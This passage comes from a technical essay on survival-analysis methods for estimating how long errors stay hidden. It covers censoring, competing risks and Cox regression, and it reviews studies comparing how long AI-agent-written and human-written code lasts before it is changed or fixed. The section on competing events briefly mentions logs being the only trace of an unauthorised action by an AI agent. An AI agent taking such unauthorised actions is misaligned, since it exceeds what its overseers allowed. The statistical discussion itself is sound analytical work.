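Putter and Andersen conclude that cure models should rarely be the method of choice in medicine. Besides the false plateaus, they object that patients who never relapse often die of something else first, which is a competing event. Sy and Taylor, who work with cure models, cite Farewell's 1986 warning against using them indiscriminately. They ask for good biological and statistical evidence of a cured group, long follow-up, a large sample and few subjects lost while events can still occur.

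Work items meet the first of these conditions better than most patients do, since some work has no errors. A model that does not allow for error-free items can be seriously wrong. If an analyst assumed that an error would eventually surface in all of the agents' pull requests, at a constant hazard, the 4.5 per cent with a fix within 30 days would imply a mean latency of about 650 days. A model with a cured share gave 11 days from the same data. Neither figure is reliable, but the 650-day figure is worse because most of the errors it describes do not exist.

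The sceptics are right about the estimate of p. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues summarise work by Othus and colleagues, who analysed six cancer trials at two follow-up times each. The early estimates of mean survival sometimes differed meaningfully from the later ones, in no predictable direction. An analyst of errors can run a similar check by cutting the record off at several earlier dates and fitting the model to each version. If p keeps rising as follow-up gets longer, the curve has not reached its plateau. If p stays the same, the curve may have reached its plateau, but a long period between audits with few discoveries would produce the same result.

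### Rechecking a random sample of old work

Rechecking old work gives more direct evidence. Suppose a company has 10,000 items that are two years old, and people have found errors in 400 of them. Reviewers examine a random sample of 300 of the other 9,600 from scratch and find errors in 24, or 8 per cent. That implies that about 770 of the 9,600 contain a hidden error. So 12 per cent of all the items contain an error, and people found 34 per cent of the faulty items within two years. Allowing for chance in the sample, the share found lies between 26 and 43 per cent.

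The sample has to be random. If reviewers choose items that look suspicious, they will overestimate the number of hidden errors, and if they choose items that are easy to check, they will probably underestimate it. They should also confirm each error they report, because when most items are sound, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that many of the reported errors are false.

Reviewers will miss some errors. To measure how many, the company can add 50 items with known errors without telling the reviewers which ones they are. If the reviewers find the errors in 40 of these, they catch 80 per cent. Correcting for the errors they miss raises the number of faulty items in the review from 24 to 30 and the estimated number with a hidden error to 960, and it lowers the share found within two years to 29 per cent. Even this correction is probably too small, because known errors are likely to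 be easier to see than those not yet found.

A single recheck cannot show whether a hidden error would have surfaced later, so the company needs to recheck samples of several ages. In the first case of the earlier comparison, all errors surface, after a mean of 60 months. In the second, only half surface, after a mean of 28.4 months. About 90 per cent are still hidden at month 6 in both cases, but at month 60, 37 per cent are still hidden in the first and 56 per cent in the second. A recheck of last month's work could not distinguish the two cases, however thorough it was. Old work has drawbacks, though, because earlier agents produced it and some of it has been deleted.

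### Comparing two searches

Mixing known errors into the sample is a simple form of *capture–recapture*, a method that ecologists use to count animals. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count the marked animals in a second catch. For errors, two reviewers search the same items independently and compare their lists.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 60 errors, the second finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 30 of the first reviewer's 60, or half. If she also found half of all the errors, her 50 imply a total of 100. In general, with n₁ and n₂ errors on the two lists and m on both, the estimate is

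N = n₁ n₂ / m.

Together the reviewers have found 80 different errors out of an estimated total of about 100, so about 20 are left. A 95 per cent interval for the total is roughly 84 to 115.

The calculation assumes that an error found by the first reviewer is no easier for the second to find than any other error. This is rarely true, because obvious errors are obvious to both. Suppose there are 200 errors, 100 easy to find and 100 hard. The first reviewer finds 60 of the easy ones and the second finds 50, but each finds only 10 of the hard ones. The first list then has 70 errors, the second has 60, and on average 31 are on both. The estimate is 135, which misses about a third of the errors. If neither reviewer could find any of the hard ones, the lists would have 60 and 50 errors, with 30 on both. The estimate would then be 100, half the true number, and the reviewers could not tell from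 the lists that it was wrong.

Adding reviewers of the same kind would not solve this, because two copies of one AI model, or two people working from the same checklist, are likely to miss the same errors. Combining searches that work differently is better, such as a person who reads the code and a test suite that runs it. When two searches tend to find the same errors, an estimate of the total based on their overlap is best treated as a minimum. The estimate can be too high if the reviewers divide the work between them, because their lists will then overlap less than those from independent searches would.

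## Errors removed or lost from view before anyone finds them

Reviewers can only recheck work that still exists, and much faulty work disappears before anyone notices its errors. For example, developers might rewrite a module to add a feature, an analyst might replace a report, or a company might delete old logs. An error lost this way may never have a discovery date.

Software errors may well disappear unnoticed more often than they are repaired. *Wait For It* (2019) examined commits that removed comments in which developers admit that code needs more work. In 58 per cent of cases the commit did not fix the problem, and often it removed the code along with the comment. Developers knew about those problems, and errors that nobody knows about are probably even more likely to disappear without a fix. Fixes are also hard to tell from removals. Li and Yang (2022), in *Tracking the Evolution of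 Static Code Warnings*, present a tool that separates static-analysis warnings that developers fixed from those that disappeared for other reasons, such as deletion of the code, but only 69.9 per cent of the warnings it labelled as fixed had really been fixed.

### Competing events and censoring

A *competing event* makes an error impossible to discover, while censoring only prevents the analyst from observing its discovery. The analyst can tell them apart by asking whether anyone could still find the error afterwards.

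| What happens | Could anyone still find the error? | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers rewrite the faulty code | No, unless they search old versions | Competing event |
| Logs expire | No, if the logs held the only trace | Competing event |
| A newer report supersedes a faulty one | Yes, while people still use the old one | Censoring, if follow-up stops there |
| A project closes its bug tracker | Yes, if people still run the software | Censoring |
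| The analysis date arrives | Yes | Censoring |

Whether an error can still be found can depend on who is looking. If an AI company's logs expire, its staff may lose their only chance of finding an unauthorised action by an AI agent, but the organisation whose system the agent entered may still have traces of it.

### When items leave because they look safe

Censoring is *independent* if the items that leave follow-up would have fared like those of the same age that stay, and *informative* otherwise. The Kaplan–Meier estimator assumes independent censoring.

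Suppose 1,000 items each contain an error. People find errors at a rate of 0.10 a month in the half that look risky and 0.02 a month in the half that look safe. After three months, a company stops monitoring four fifths of the safe-looking items whose errors have not been found. If it had kept monitoring every item, people would have found 46 per cent of the errors by month 12. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is too high, at 58 per cent, because the method assumes that people would have found errors in the dropped items at the same rate as in the remaining items, most of which look risky. If the company had withdrawn its riskiest items instead, the estimate would have been too low.

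*Inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* can correct this if the company recorded why it dropped each item. The analyst estimates the probability that an item of each kind is still monitored at each age, weights each remaining item by one divided by that probability, and uses the weighted counts in the Kaplan–Meier formula. In the example, one in five safe-looking items stays, so each of these counts as five after month 3. People find errors in about 16 of them by month 12, which count as 78. Adding these to the 159 errors found before month 3 and the 220 found later in risky-looking items brings the estimate back to 46 per cent.

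The weights work only if, among items that look equally safe, the company did not choose which to drop based on anything else related to discovery. If a reviewer dropped items on an accurate but unrecorded hunch, the estimate would still be too high, and no one could tell from the data. The company also has to keep some items of every kind. If it drops all the safe-looking items, their probability of being kept is zero and no weight can replace them. If it keeps one in a hundred, about five remain and each counts as a hundred, so a single discovery among them raises the estimated share found by ten percentage points.

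A company can avoid most of these problems by choosing at random which safe-looking items to keep under monitoring. It then knows each item's probability of being kept and doesn't have to estimate it.

### Three measures of discovery

Weights help with items that the analyst can no longer see. Errors in code that has been replaced need different treatment, because there is no later discovery to estimate. Suppose every item contains an error, people find errors at a rate of 0.05 a month, and developers replace faulty code at the same rate without noticing the error.

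The *cause-specific hazard* of discovery is the rate at which people find errors among those still in place and not yet found. Here it is 0.05 a month. Lindqvist (2006), in *Competing Risks*, notes that older literature calls it the crude hazard rate. To estimate it, an analyst divides discoveries by the number of items still at risk, and can treat replacement as censoring.

The *cumulative incidence* is the share of all errors that people have found by age t. If a is the cause-specific hazard of discovery, b is that of replacement and both are constant, then

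I(t) = a / (a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a + b)t)).

By month 12 this is 35 per cent. One minus the Kaplan–Meier curve gives 45 per cent, because it treats replaced errors as if people could still find them. When hazards vary, the *Aalen–Johansen estimator* gives the cumulative incidence:

I(t) = Σ S(t_j−) × d_j / n_j.

Here S(t_j−) is the share of items with no discovery and no replacement just before age t_j, d_j is the number of discoveries at that age, and n_j is the number of items still at risk.

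In the ten items used to illustrate the Kaplan–Meier curve, errors surfaced at months 1, 3, 3 and 7, and three other items left observation at months 2, 5 and 5. If those three left because follow-up ended, the estimated share with an error found by month 8 is 49 per cent. If developers had deleted them, the Aalen–Johansen sum would be 1 × 1/10 + 0.8 × 2/8 + 0.4 × 1/4, or 40 per cent. This equals the raw share of four in ten, which is correct if the items no longer exist but too low if they only left view.

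The *subdistribution hazard*, which Fine and Gray made the basis of a regression model in 1999, divides the rate of discovery by the share of errors that nobody has found, including those already replaced:

h*(t) = I′(t) / (1 − I(t)), where I′(t) is the slope of I(t).

A Fine–Gray regression keeps errors in the denominator after they are removed undetected. This ties the hazard directly to the cumulative incidence, so the regression shows whether a characteristic is associated with a larger or smaller share of errors found. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* uses this regression to compare AI-written and human code.

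The table shows what happens when developers replace code twice as fast but people find errors at the same rate as before.

| | Replacement at 0.05 a month | Replacement at 0.10 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Cause-specific hazard of discovery | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One minus Kaplan–Meier, month 12 | 45% | 45% |
| Share of errors found by month 12 | 35% | 28% |
| Share of errors ever found | 50% | 33% |
| Subdistribution hazard, month 12 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
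| Average latency of errors ever found | 10 months | 6.7 months |

A cause-specific comparison would show no difference between the two columns. In a subdistribution comparison, the hazard summed over the year is 24 per cent lower with faster replacement. Both results are correct. A manager needs the cause-specific hazard to tell whether reviewers have become slower, and the cumulative incidence to tell how many errors will ever be found.

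Analysts can easily compute one hazard when they mean to compute the other. Once someone had rewritten a line of code, Gurov meant to remove it from the count of lines that could still be deleted. He discovered that his software had kept rewritten lines in the count, as the subdistribution hazard does, for three years on average. This mistake made features that protect a line from deletion seem increasingly protective as the line aged.

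Replacement shortens the average latency on a list of found errors (last row of the table), as growth does, because errors that take longer to find are more likely to disappear first. Correcting the list for truncation does not undo this. If the discovery hazard and the replacement rate are both 0.05 a month, a perfect correction gives an average of 10 months. That is right for the errors that people eventually find, but an error that stays in place takes 20 months to find on average. A company that starts rewriting its code more often will therefore see its average latency fall even if its reviewers are no faster.

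da Silva and Alvares (2026), in *The C-index illusion*, measured how much the choice of estimator matters for 6,457 loans from the lending platform Bondora. Borrowers who repay early can no longer default, so early repayment competes with default. When da Silva and Alvares treated it as censoring, the estimated share of loans in default after twelve months was 22.2 per cent. The Aalen–Johansen estimate was 20.0 per cent. Nobody could doubt the direction, since treating a competing event as censoring always pushes the estimate up. The useful finding is how uneven the effect was. It added 0.2 percentage points for the safest loans and 3.9 for the riskiest, so it also exaggerated the difference between them. A comparison of two coding agents could go wrong in the same way.

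### If nothing had been replaced

The Kaplan–Meier estimate is that people would have found 45 per cent of the errors by month 12 if developers had replaced nothing. This is correct if discovery and replacement are independent, but often they are not. Lindqvist gives the example of a maintenance crew that services a machine because it seems about to fail. Similarly, developers may rewrite a module because it has been behaving strangely, just before they would have found the error in it.

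We describe such a link by giving each error two times: the age at which people would find it if nobody replaced it, and the age at which developers would replace it if nobody found it. The record shows only the earlier time and whether the error was found or replaced. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that we cannot tell from such data whether the two times are linked, because whatever their true relationship, some model with independent times produces exactly the same record.

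The proof constructs that model from the cause-specific hazards. If the rates of discovery and replacement at age t are a(t) and b(t), then two independent times with those hazards produce the same numbers of discoveries and replacements at every age. A larger sample would only make the estimates of a(t) and b(t) more precise. Tsiatis concluded that a good fit from a model with independent times is not evidence that the times are independent.

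Wrongly assuming independence can make an estimate very inaccurate. Tsiatis gives an example with two linked causes of death. For one set of values, 37 per cent of individuals would live to age 10 if only one of the causes existed, but an analyst who assumed independence would calculate 14 per cent.

The data still limit the share of errors that people would have found by month 12 if none had been replaced. Peterson published these limits in 1976. The share is lowest if people would have found none of the replaced errors by then, which leaves the observed 35 per cent. It is highest if they would have found every replaced error just after its replacement, which gives the total found or replaced, 70 per cent. The true share can be anywhere between the two.

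Assuming a shape for the distribution narrows the range. If latency without replacement is exponential, its hazard is between 0.05 and 0.10 a month, according to a result by Bedford and Meilijson as described by Lindqvist. Between 45 and 70 per cent of errors would then be found by month 12. Assuming independence gives the lowest hazard in that range, and therefore the slowest discovery compatible with the data for an exponential distribution.

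Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent Competing Risks and Summary Survival Curves*, show how to narrow the range without choosing a shape. The analyst states how much faster or slower people would have found the replaced errors than errors of the same age that stayed in place. If the ratio of these two rates is known to lie between one half and two, the share found by month 12 in our example lies between 41 and 52 per cent.

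They tried this on 167 patients in a prostate cancer study who had died of cardiovascular causes. Death from heart attack was the event of interest, and the 54 deaths from stroke or pulmonary embolism were competing events. At 38 months the Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival was 47.5 per cent, and Peterson's limits were 35.3 and 53.9 per cent. Allowing the ratio to vary between one half and two narrowed the range to 43.7 to 50.3 per cent. The narrower range is only as reliable as the limits chosen for the ratio, but a reviewer can at least form an opinion about whether errors in replaced code were twice as likely to be found.

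In further calculations, Slud and Rubinstein found that the Kaplan–Meier curve was noticeably wrong only when censoring was heavy and strongly linked to the risk of death. In one case, two thirds of patients were censored, and those most likely to die were also most likely to leave. The curve showed 48 per cent survival when true survival was 40 per cent. This result is less reassuring for code, where errors replaced before anyone finds them may well outnumber those discovered.

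### Whether the question makes sense

Some statisticians reject questions about hypothetical survival times. Slud and Rubinstein mention critics in the 1970s who found such times hard to interpret. Cause-specific hazards and cumulative incidence avoid this difficulty because they describe only what happened. Tsiatis thought a realistic treatment had to start from the biology of how causes of death interact, which hypothetical survival times are too crude to describe.

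Others need an answer to make a decision. Lindqvist points out that engineers deciding how much maintenance to do need to know when machines would fail without it. Zhang, Jung and Nam (2026), in *Bootstrap-Aggregated Method-of-Moments Estimation of the Copula Correlation Parameter for Marginal Survival Inference*, want to know how well a drug would work if no patients withdrew from the trial.

Asking how many errors people would find without a competing event makes sense when someone could remove that event without changing the search. A company that deletes its logs after a year can ask how many more unauthorised actions it would find if it kept them for two. Every log expires at the same age, however hard its errors are to find, so deletion does not bias the data from the first year, though those data do not cover the second. Asking how many errors people would find if nobody ever rewrote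 code makes much less sense, because developers also find errors by reading the code they rewrite. Stopping the rewriting would therefore change the discovery hazard too, and no statistical method can estimate by how much from these data alone.

### Trying out different degrees of dependence

When the question makes sense, an analyst can calculate the answer for several degrees of dependence between the time to discovery and the time to replacement. The usual tool is a *copula*, a function that combines two separate distributions into a joint one. *Kendall's tau* measures the strength of the dependence. For two errors picked at random, it is the probability that the one people would find sooner is also the one developers would replace sooner, minus the probability that it is the one they would replace later.

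Lindqvist describes a result by Zheng and Klein that the data determine both distributions if the copula is known. This result lets the analyst choose a copula and a value of tau, then use the *copula-graphic estimator* to work out the discovery curve they imply. Repeating this for other values of tau shows how much the curve depends on tau. When tau is zero and the times are independent, the estimator gives the Kaplan–Meier curve.

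With the Clayton copula, the share of errors that nobody has found or replaced is

S(t) = (S_d(t)^(−θ) + S_r(t)^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ), with θ = 2τ/(1 − τ).

S_d is the share of errors that would still be undiscovered if nobody replaced anything, and S_r is the share that would still be in place if nobody found anything. In the example, S(12) is 0.301, and S_d equals S_r because the two hazards are the same. If tau is 0.5, θ is 2, so 1/0.301² = 2/S_d² − 1. S_d is therefore 0.41, so people would have found 59 per cent of the errors.

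| Kendall's tau | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share found by month 12 if nothing were replaced | 41% | 45% | 51% | 59% | 66% |

The choice of copula matters less here than the choice of tau. The Gumbel copula with a tau of 0.5 gives 57 per cent instead of 59. But the analyst cannot determine tau from the data, so only outside knowledge can narrow the range in the table.

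Gurov's study suggests where the link may be weak. His models could barely predict which lines in a project would disappear with their file or in a large deletion. Given two lines from the same project, they ranked them correctly about 55 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. For small local edits, the figure was 71 per cent. Large deletions thus seem to depend little on the individual line, so a tau near zero is more plausible for them than for local rewriting, which may well be concentrated in code where people also find errors quickly. However, the models used only information available when a line was written, so they could have missed a link that developed later.

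Some researchers still try to estimate tau. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which data on subjects' characteristics make this possible in some regression models. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that both times follow exponential, Weibull or lognormal distributions, then choose the parameters, including tau, that best reproduce five features of the data: the share of subjects with the event, and the mean and variance of the logarithm of time, calculated separately for subjects with and without the event.

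In an HIV trial of 1,054 patients, 284 reached the main endpoint, 381 withdrew and 389 were still being followed when the study ended. Applied to these data, this method gave an estimated tau of 0.31. Combination therapy roughly halved the hazard of the endpoint, whether tau was taken to be 0.31 or independence was assumed. With tau assumed to be 0.8, the reduction was only 31 per cent.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the estimate of 0.31. By Tsiatis's theorem, some model with independent times fits these patients equally well, so the preference for 0.31 comes from the assumed distributions. Zhang and colleagues also combined withdrawals with patients whose follow-up ended with the study. The end of a study usually has nothing to do with a patient's health, so a tau for the combined group may not describe withdrawal. *Copula based dependent censoring in cure models with covariates*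 (2026) separates the two kinds of censoring and allows for subjects who never have the event. This suits data on errors better, since many items have no error and the analysis date censors most of the recent items.

Other recent work still assumes values for tau and varies them. Da Silva and Alvares could not test how strongly censoring was linked to hard-drive failure, so they recalculated the accuracy of a failure model for values of tau from 0 to 0.75. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) also varies tau, but its version of the method gives only bounds on the two curves, even when tau is fixed.

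These methods are all hard to check on real data because nobody knows the hypothetical times. According to *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers evaluate survival models, most papers on dependent censoring therefore report results on synthetic data. Some have claimed record accuracy on real data using measures that assume independent censoring.

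## Comparing discovery times for AI-written and human-written work

Analysts may be able to tell which of two kinds of work has errors that stay hidden longer, even if they cannot tell how long, because a bias that affects both kinds equally mostly cancels out. Several studies have compared AI-written and human-written code in this way. Some found that people change AI code sooner, some found that they change it later, and some found no difference. The studies count different events, and AI and human code differ in age and in the projects they come from, so not all the biases cancel.

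### The log-rank test

Suppose an AI agent wrote four of the ten items used earlier to illustrate the Kaplan–Meier curve, and people wrote the other six. Errors surfaced in three of the AI-written items, at months 1, 3 and 7, and in one human-written item, at month 3. The *log-rank test* compares these counts with the counts expected if both groups had the same discovery hazard.

| Age, months | AI items under follow-up | Human items under follow-up | Errors found | Expected in AI items | Found in AI items |
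|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Total | | | 4 | 1.65 | 3 |

At month 3, three of the eight items under follow-up were AI items, so we would expect them to account for three eighths of the two discoveries. Over all ages, the AI items had 1.35 more discoveries than expected. The standard error of this excess is 0.94, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 15 per cent of the time.

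The test doesn't measure how large the difference is, and it can miss a difference that changes direction. If people found errors faster in AI items during the first month and more slowly afterwards, the early excess and the later shortfall could cancel out.

### Cox regression and the hazard ratio

*Cox regression* estimates the size of the difference. It assumes that the hazard for an AI item is a constant multiple of the hazard for a human item of the same age:

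h_AI(t) = θ × h_human(t).

The multiple θ is the *hazard ratio*. An analyst can add further multiples for other characteristics, such as the type of file.

To estimate θ, the analyst calculates a probability for each discovery. At month 1, four AI items and six human items were under follow-up, and an error surfaced in one of the AI items. Given that an error surfaced in one of the ten, the probability that it was in that particular item is θ / (4θ + 6). The *partial likelihood* is the product of these probabilities over all the discoveries, and the estimate is the value of θ that makes it largest. The human hazard cancels out of each probability, so the analyst doesn't have to assume how it changes over time. For the ten items, the estimate is a little over 4, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.45 to more than 40.

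In an example from Rahman and colleagues, people change one in 1,000 of the remaining human-written lines of code on a given day. A hazard ratio of 0.8 then means that they change 0.8 in 1,000 of the remaining AI-written lines. Because the ratio compares rates rather than durations, a ratio of 0.5 means that the average latency is twice as long for AI-written work only if latencies are exponentially distributed and every item contains an error.

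### Twice the errors, found half as fast

As in the earlier comparison of old and new coding agents, the hazard ratio per item depends on both the number of errors and how quickly they are found. It can therefore change with age even when the hazard ratio per error is constant. Suppose that latencies are exponential, that 20 per cent of AI items contain an error, with a mean latency of 12 months, and that 10 per cent of human items contain one, with a mean latency of 6 months.

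| Age | AI items with an error found | Human items with an error found | Hazard ratio per item | Hazard ratio per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 months | 4.4% | 3.9% | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 12 months | 12.6% | 8.6% | 2.8 | 0.5 |

After one month, the two groups look almost the same, because the AI items' extra errors and slower discovery nearly cancel out. A Cox regression would give a hazard ratio of about 1.1 from the first three months of data and about 1.5 from the first year, because it averages the ratio over the item ages in the data.

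As long as most items have no known error, the hazard ratio per item is roughly the ratio of hidden errors per item multiplied by the ratio of discovery hazards per error. A ratio of 1.5 soon after completion could therefore mean 50 per cent more hidden errors found at the same speed, the same number found 50 per cent faster, or three times as many found half as fast.

Analysts usually check whether the ratio is constant by examining *Schoenfeld residuals*. They code each discovery as 1 if it was in an AI item and 0 if it was in a human item, then subtract the model's predicted probability that it was in an AI item. If the ratio is constant, the residuals scatter around zero at every age. In the example above, they would tend to be negative at first and positive later. Such a trend can mean that the two groups differ in both the number of errors and the speed of discovery, but a change in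 how people search can also cause it.

### Differences between projects

Suppose that people change lines at a rate of 0.20 a month in a busy project and 0.02 a month in a quiet one, whoever wrote them. If 80 per cent of the AI lines but only 20 per cent of the human lines are in the busy project, the pooled rates are 0.164 for AI lines and 0.056 for human lines. The pooled hazard ratio therefore starts at 2.9, although the ratio within each project is 1.

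*Stratification* avoids this by giving each project its own baseline hazard. When someone changes a line, the analyst calculates probabilities only among lines from the same project. A project with only one kind of code then contributes nothing to the comparison. Of the 215 projects that Rahman and colleagues studied, only 31 had both human code and code by Devin, an agent that developers assign whole tasks to.

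Projects can differ widely even in a stratified analysis. In one project in the same data, people changed 17 per cent of the lines from AI assistants and 93 per cent of the lines from humans. In another, the figures were 73 per cent and 1 per cent. An average over such projects depends heavily on which ones are in the sample.

Lines from one project also tend to change together, as in Gurov's data, and standard errors *clustered by project* allow for this. The analyst adds up the contributions of each project's lines to the estimate and judges the uncertainty from how much these totals vary between projects. For Devin's code, Rahman and colleagues estimated a hazard ratio of 0.90 across all projects. The 95 per cent interval was 0.88 to 0.91 when they treated the 644,177 lines in the analysis as independent and 0.43 to 1.89 when they clustered by project.

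### More bug fixes in AI code

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller followed lines of code merged into 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. They labelled a commit as AI-written if its author name, email address or signature matched a known agent. They followed each line until a later commit changed or deleted it, and classified that later commit by its purpose. Their Cox models stratify by project, adjust for file type and cluster the standard errors by project.

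| What happened to the line | Hazard ratio, AI against human | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any change or deletion | 1.11 | 0.85 to 1.45 |
| Any corrective change | 1.49 | 1.05 to 2.12 |
| Bug fix | 1.51 | 1.06 to 2.16 |
| Security fix | 1.20 | 0.82 to 1.75 |
| Reversal of the original commit | 1.42 | 0.57 to 3.54 |

Within 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0 per cent of AI lines and 2.7 per cent of human lines (cumulative incidence). The gap appeared almost immediately after merging and then stayed roughly constant.

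Parallel curves would mean that after the first few weeks, both kinds of code received bug fixes at about the same rate. The hazard ratio of 1.51 may therefore mostly reflect errors found early. Xia and Miller compared the corrective hazard ratio before and after day 21 and found no clear difference. But the interval for the whole period is already wide, so their comparison could easily have missed a change.

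The closest proxy for a discovery date in these data is the bug-fixing commit, which comes after the discovery, sometimes long after. The commit may also change sound lines along with faulty ones. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which up to 15 per cent of bug fixes were mixed with unrelated changes. If developers fix an error by adding a missing check, they may leave the original lines unchanged, and the data then show no event.

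Xia and Miller also ran a security scanner on the code before and after each commit, which offers a rough way to separate how many errors there are from how quickly people find them. AI commits introduced 1.14 times as many security warnings per line as human commits. Dividing the hazard ratio for security fixes by 1.14 gives 1.05, with an interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. This result gives no sign that people find security flaws faster or more slowly in AI code, but the estimate is imprecise, and many security fixes concern flaws that the scanner does not flag.

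Different people and different agents also work on the two kinds of code. Agents made nearly half of the bug fixes to AI lines. How much checking a project does seems to matter too. With each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests that a project merged without review, the hazard ratio for changes of any kind was about 6 per cent higher. This is only an association, and the project characteristics in that model explained just 6 per cent of the variation between projects. Data that start at the merge also leave out any error caught in review.

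### Whether AI code lasts longer

*Will It Survive?*, by Rahman and Shihab, appeared in two versions with nearly the same main result. The first covered 210,184 lines in 201 projects and gave a hazard ratio of 0.842 (interval 0.833 to 0.852) for changes of any kind, so AI-written lines seemed to last longer than human-written ones. The revised version covered 648,959 lines in 215 projects and gave a ratio of 0.83 (interval 0.75 to 0.93).

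The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the revision changed most of the method. It compares lines only within projects, gives every pull request the same weight regardless of how many lines it added, and excludes code copied from elsewhere or generated by tools. It also records far fewer changes by the end of 2025, with 28.0 per cent of AI lines and 34.5 per cent of human lines changed, compared with 61.6 per cent of all lines in the first version.

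The first version probably overcounted because it seems to have tracked lines by their position in a file, so inserting a line could make every line below it look changed. Rahman and colleagues later checked a tracker of this kind by hand and found that only 36 per cent of the changes it reported were real, compared with 99 per cent for a tracker that follows the line itself.

The revised result depends on the weighting. When every line counts equally, the hazard ratio is 0.91, with an interval of 0.69 to 1.20. This weighting describes the average line, which in these data is often part of a very large pull request. Someone deciding how much to check each contribution would probably want to weight pull requests equally instead, because that describes the average contribution.

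The ratio also changes with age. It is 1.01 in the first 14 days, 0.85 from day 14 to day 90 and 0.65 after that, so the average of 0.83 is close to the actual ratio only in the middle period. Over the first 90 days, the restricted mean time that a line stayed unchanged was only 0.8 days longer for AI lines than for human lines, and the interval for this difference includes zero.

Rahman and Shihab classified the commits that changed AI and human code to find out whether AI code lasts because it is sound or because its errors stay hidden. They reasoned that if AI code lasted only because its defects surfaced later, bug fixes should make up a larger share of changes to AI code than to human code. The shares were similar, at 35.6 per cent for AI code and 32.5 per cent for human code, and the researchers saw no sign of late defects within their observation period.

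This test works only for defects that are found before the data end. Suppose that AI and human code have the same number of errors, but that the errors in AI code take three years to find. Hardly any of them would have led to a bug fix by the end of 2025, so the share of bug fixes would be lower for AI code. The similar shares are therefore compatible with many errors that nobody has found.

### How measurement choices decide the result for Devin

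Rahman and colleagues then analysed the code from those 215 projects in 88 ways, varying how they tracked lines, what they counted as a change and which code they compared. They treated Devin separately from four assistants that developers supervise more closely: GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Claude Code.

For the supervised assistants, the direction of the difference hardly depended on the method. With standard errors clustered by project, their code lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses, 19 showed no difference, and one showed that people changed it sooner. To test whether this pattern could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the labels on the pull requests 500 times and repeated the analyses, which rarely gave as many results in the same direction. Most of the effect came from Copilot, whose lines had a hazard ratio of 0.65 relative to human lines in the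 same projects.

For Devin, the result depended on how they calculated the standard errors. Of 22 analyses that compared code across projects, the number concluding that people changed Devin's code sooner was:

- 15 when every line counted as independent
- 9 with errors clustered by pull request
- 3 with errors clustered by project

Shuffled labels produced three or more such results about a third of the time. When the researchers compared code only within projects and clustered the errors by project, none of the 22 analyses found a difference. But with only 31 projects, they could have reliably detected a difference only if people changed Devin's code at less than a third or more than three times the rate of human code, so they could have missed a smaller one.

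A single pull request had a large influence on the results. It added 36,537 lines, or 42 per cent of all Devin's lines in the data, and people had changed only 5 per cent of them by the end. When every line counted equally, the hazard ratio across projects was 0.90 with this pull request and 1.42 without it. With it included, the ratio was 1.19 when every pull request counted equally and 1.56 when every block of consecutive lines counted equally.

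The researchers also repeated Xia and Miller's comparison of corrective changes on their own data. The hazard ratio was 0.68 when simple keyword rules identified the bug fixes and 1.37 when language models identified them by reading the commits. Neither result was statistically significant. The second deserves more weight because the language models agreed with human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other, while the keyword rules did much worse. Xia and Miller's own classifier, which combined rules with a language model, agreed closely with human labels on 100 commits. The repeat therefore weakly supports Xia and Miller's finding, but that finding depends on a good classifier.

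### Short and long follow-up

Other studies have reached less favourable conclusions about AI code. According to Rahman and colleagues, Popescu and colleagues compared human commits with those of five agents after three days, one week and three weeks. Human commits kept all their added lines more often than any agent's commits, though the differences were small. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found verified fixes within 30 days for 3.68 per cent of AI pull requests and 2.34 per cent of human ones. Kraishan counted later commits to the most-changed file of each pull request over 90 days and found that no agent's pull requests had more than people's.

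| Study | Event | Follow-up | AI code compared with human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popescu and colleagues | Change to any line of a commit | Up to 3 weeks | Changed more often |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Verified fix to a pull request | 30 days | Fixed more often |
| Kraishan | Later commits to the main file | 90 days | No more often |
| Xia and Miller | Bug fix to a line | Up to 13 months | Fixed more often |
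| *Will It Survive?*, revised | Any change to a line | 5 to 12 months | Changed later, if pull requests count equally |

Both studies of fixes found that AI code gets more of them, and their results are consistent with most of the extra fixes coming early. The studies of general changes seem to disagree mostly because they cover different periods. Popescu and colleagues stopped at three weeks, and *Will It Survive?* found no advantage for AI code in the first two weeks.

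The choice of unit also matters in the shortest study. If every line has a 1 per cent chance of changing, a ten-line commit has a 90 per cent chance of staying intact and a 100-line commit has a 37 per cent chance. Larger commits by agents would therefore look less durable even if each line lasted as long as a line written by a person. *Agent or Human?* (2026) compares agents' commits with human commits from the same projects and period, and reports that Claude Code and Copilot change more lines per file than people do.

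Rahman and colleagues approximated the three-week comparison using individual lines. They found that 92 per cent of human-written lines were unchanged, compared with 82 per cent for Claude Code, 89 per cent for Devin, 93 per cent for Codex and 96 per cent for Copilot. In comparisons within projects, only Copilot's code clearly differed from human code, and it lasted longer.

Some early changes to AI code are part of the original work rather than corrections to it. When Devin changed its own code, it typically did so 2.8 days after the merge. In a sample of 20 such changes, 14 continued the same feature or fix or moved on to the next in a series of similar tasks. Counting these changes as discoveries would suggest that people find errors in Devin's code very quickly.

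The evidence on fixes is mixed. Sawada and colleagues found that later changes to AI-written files were most often new features, while changes to human-written files were most often bug fixes. These findings describe shares of all changes, not rates, so a file that gets many new features can have a smaller share of bug fixes than another file and still have more bug fixes.

### When AI work is younger

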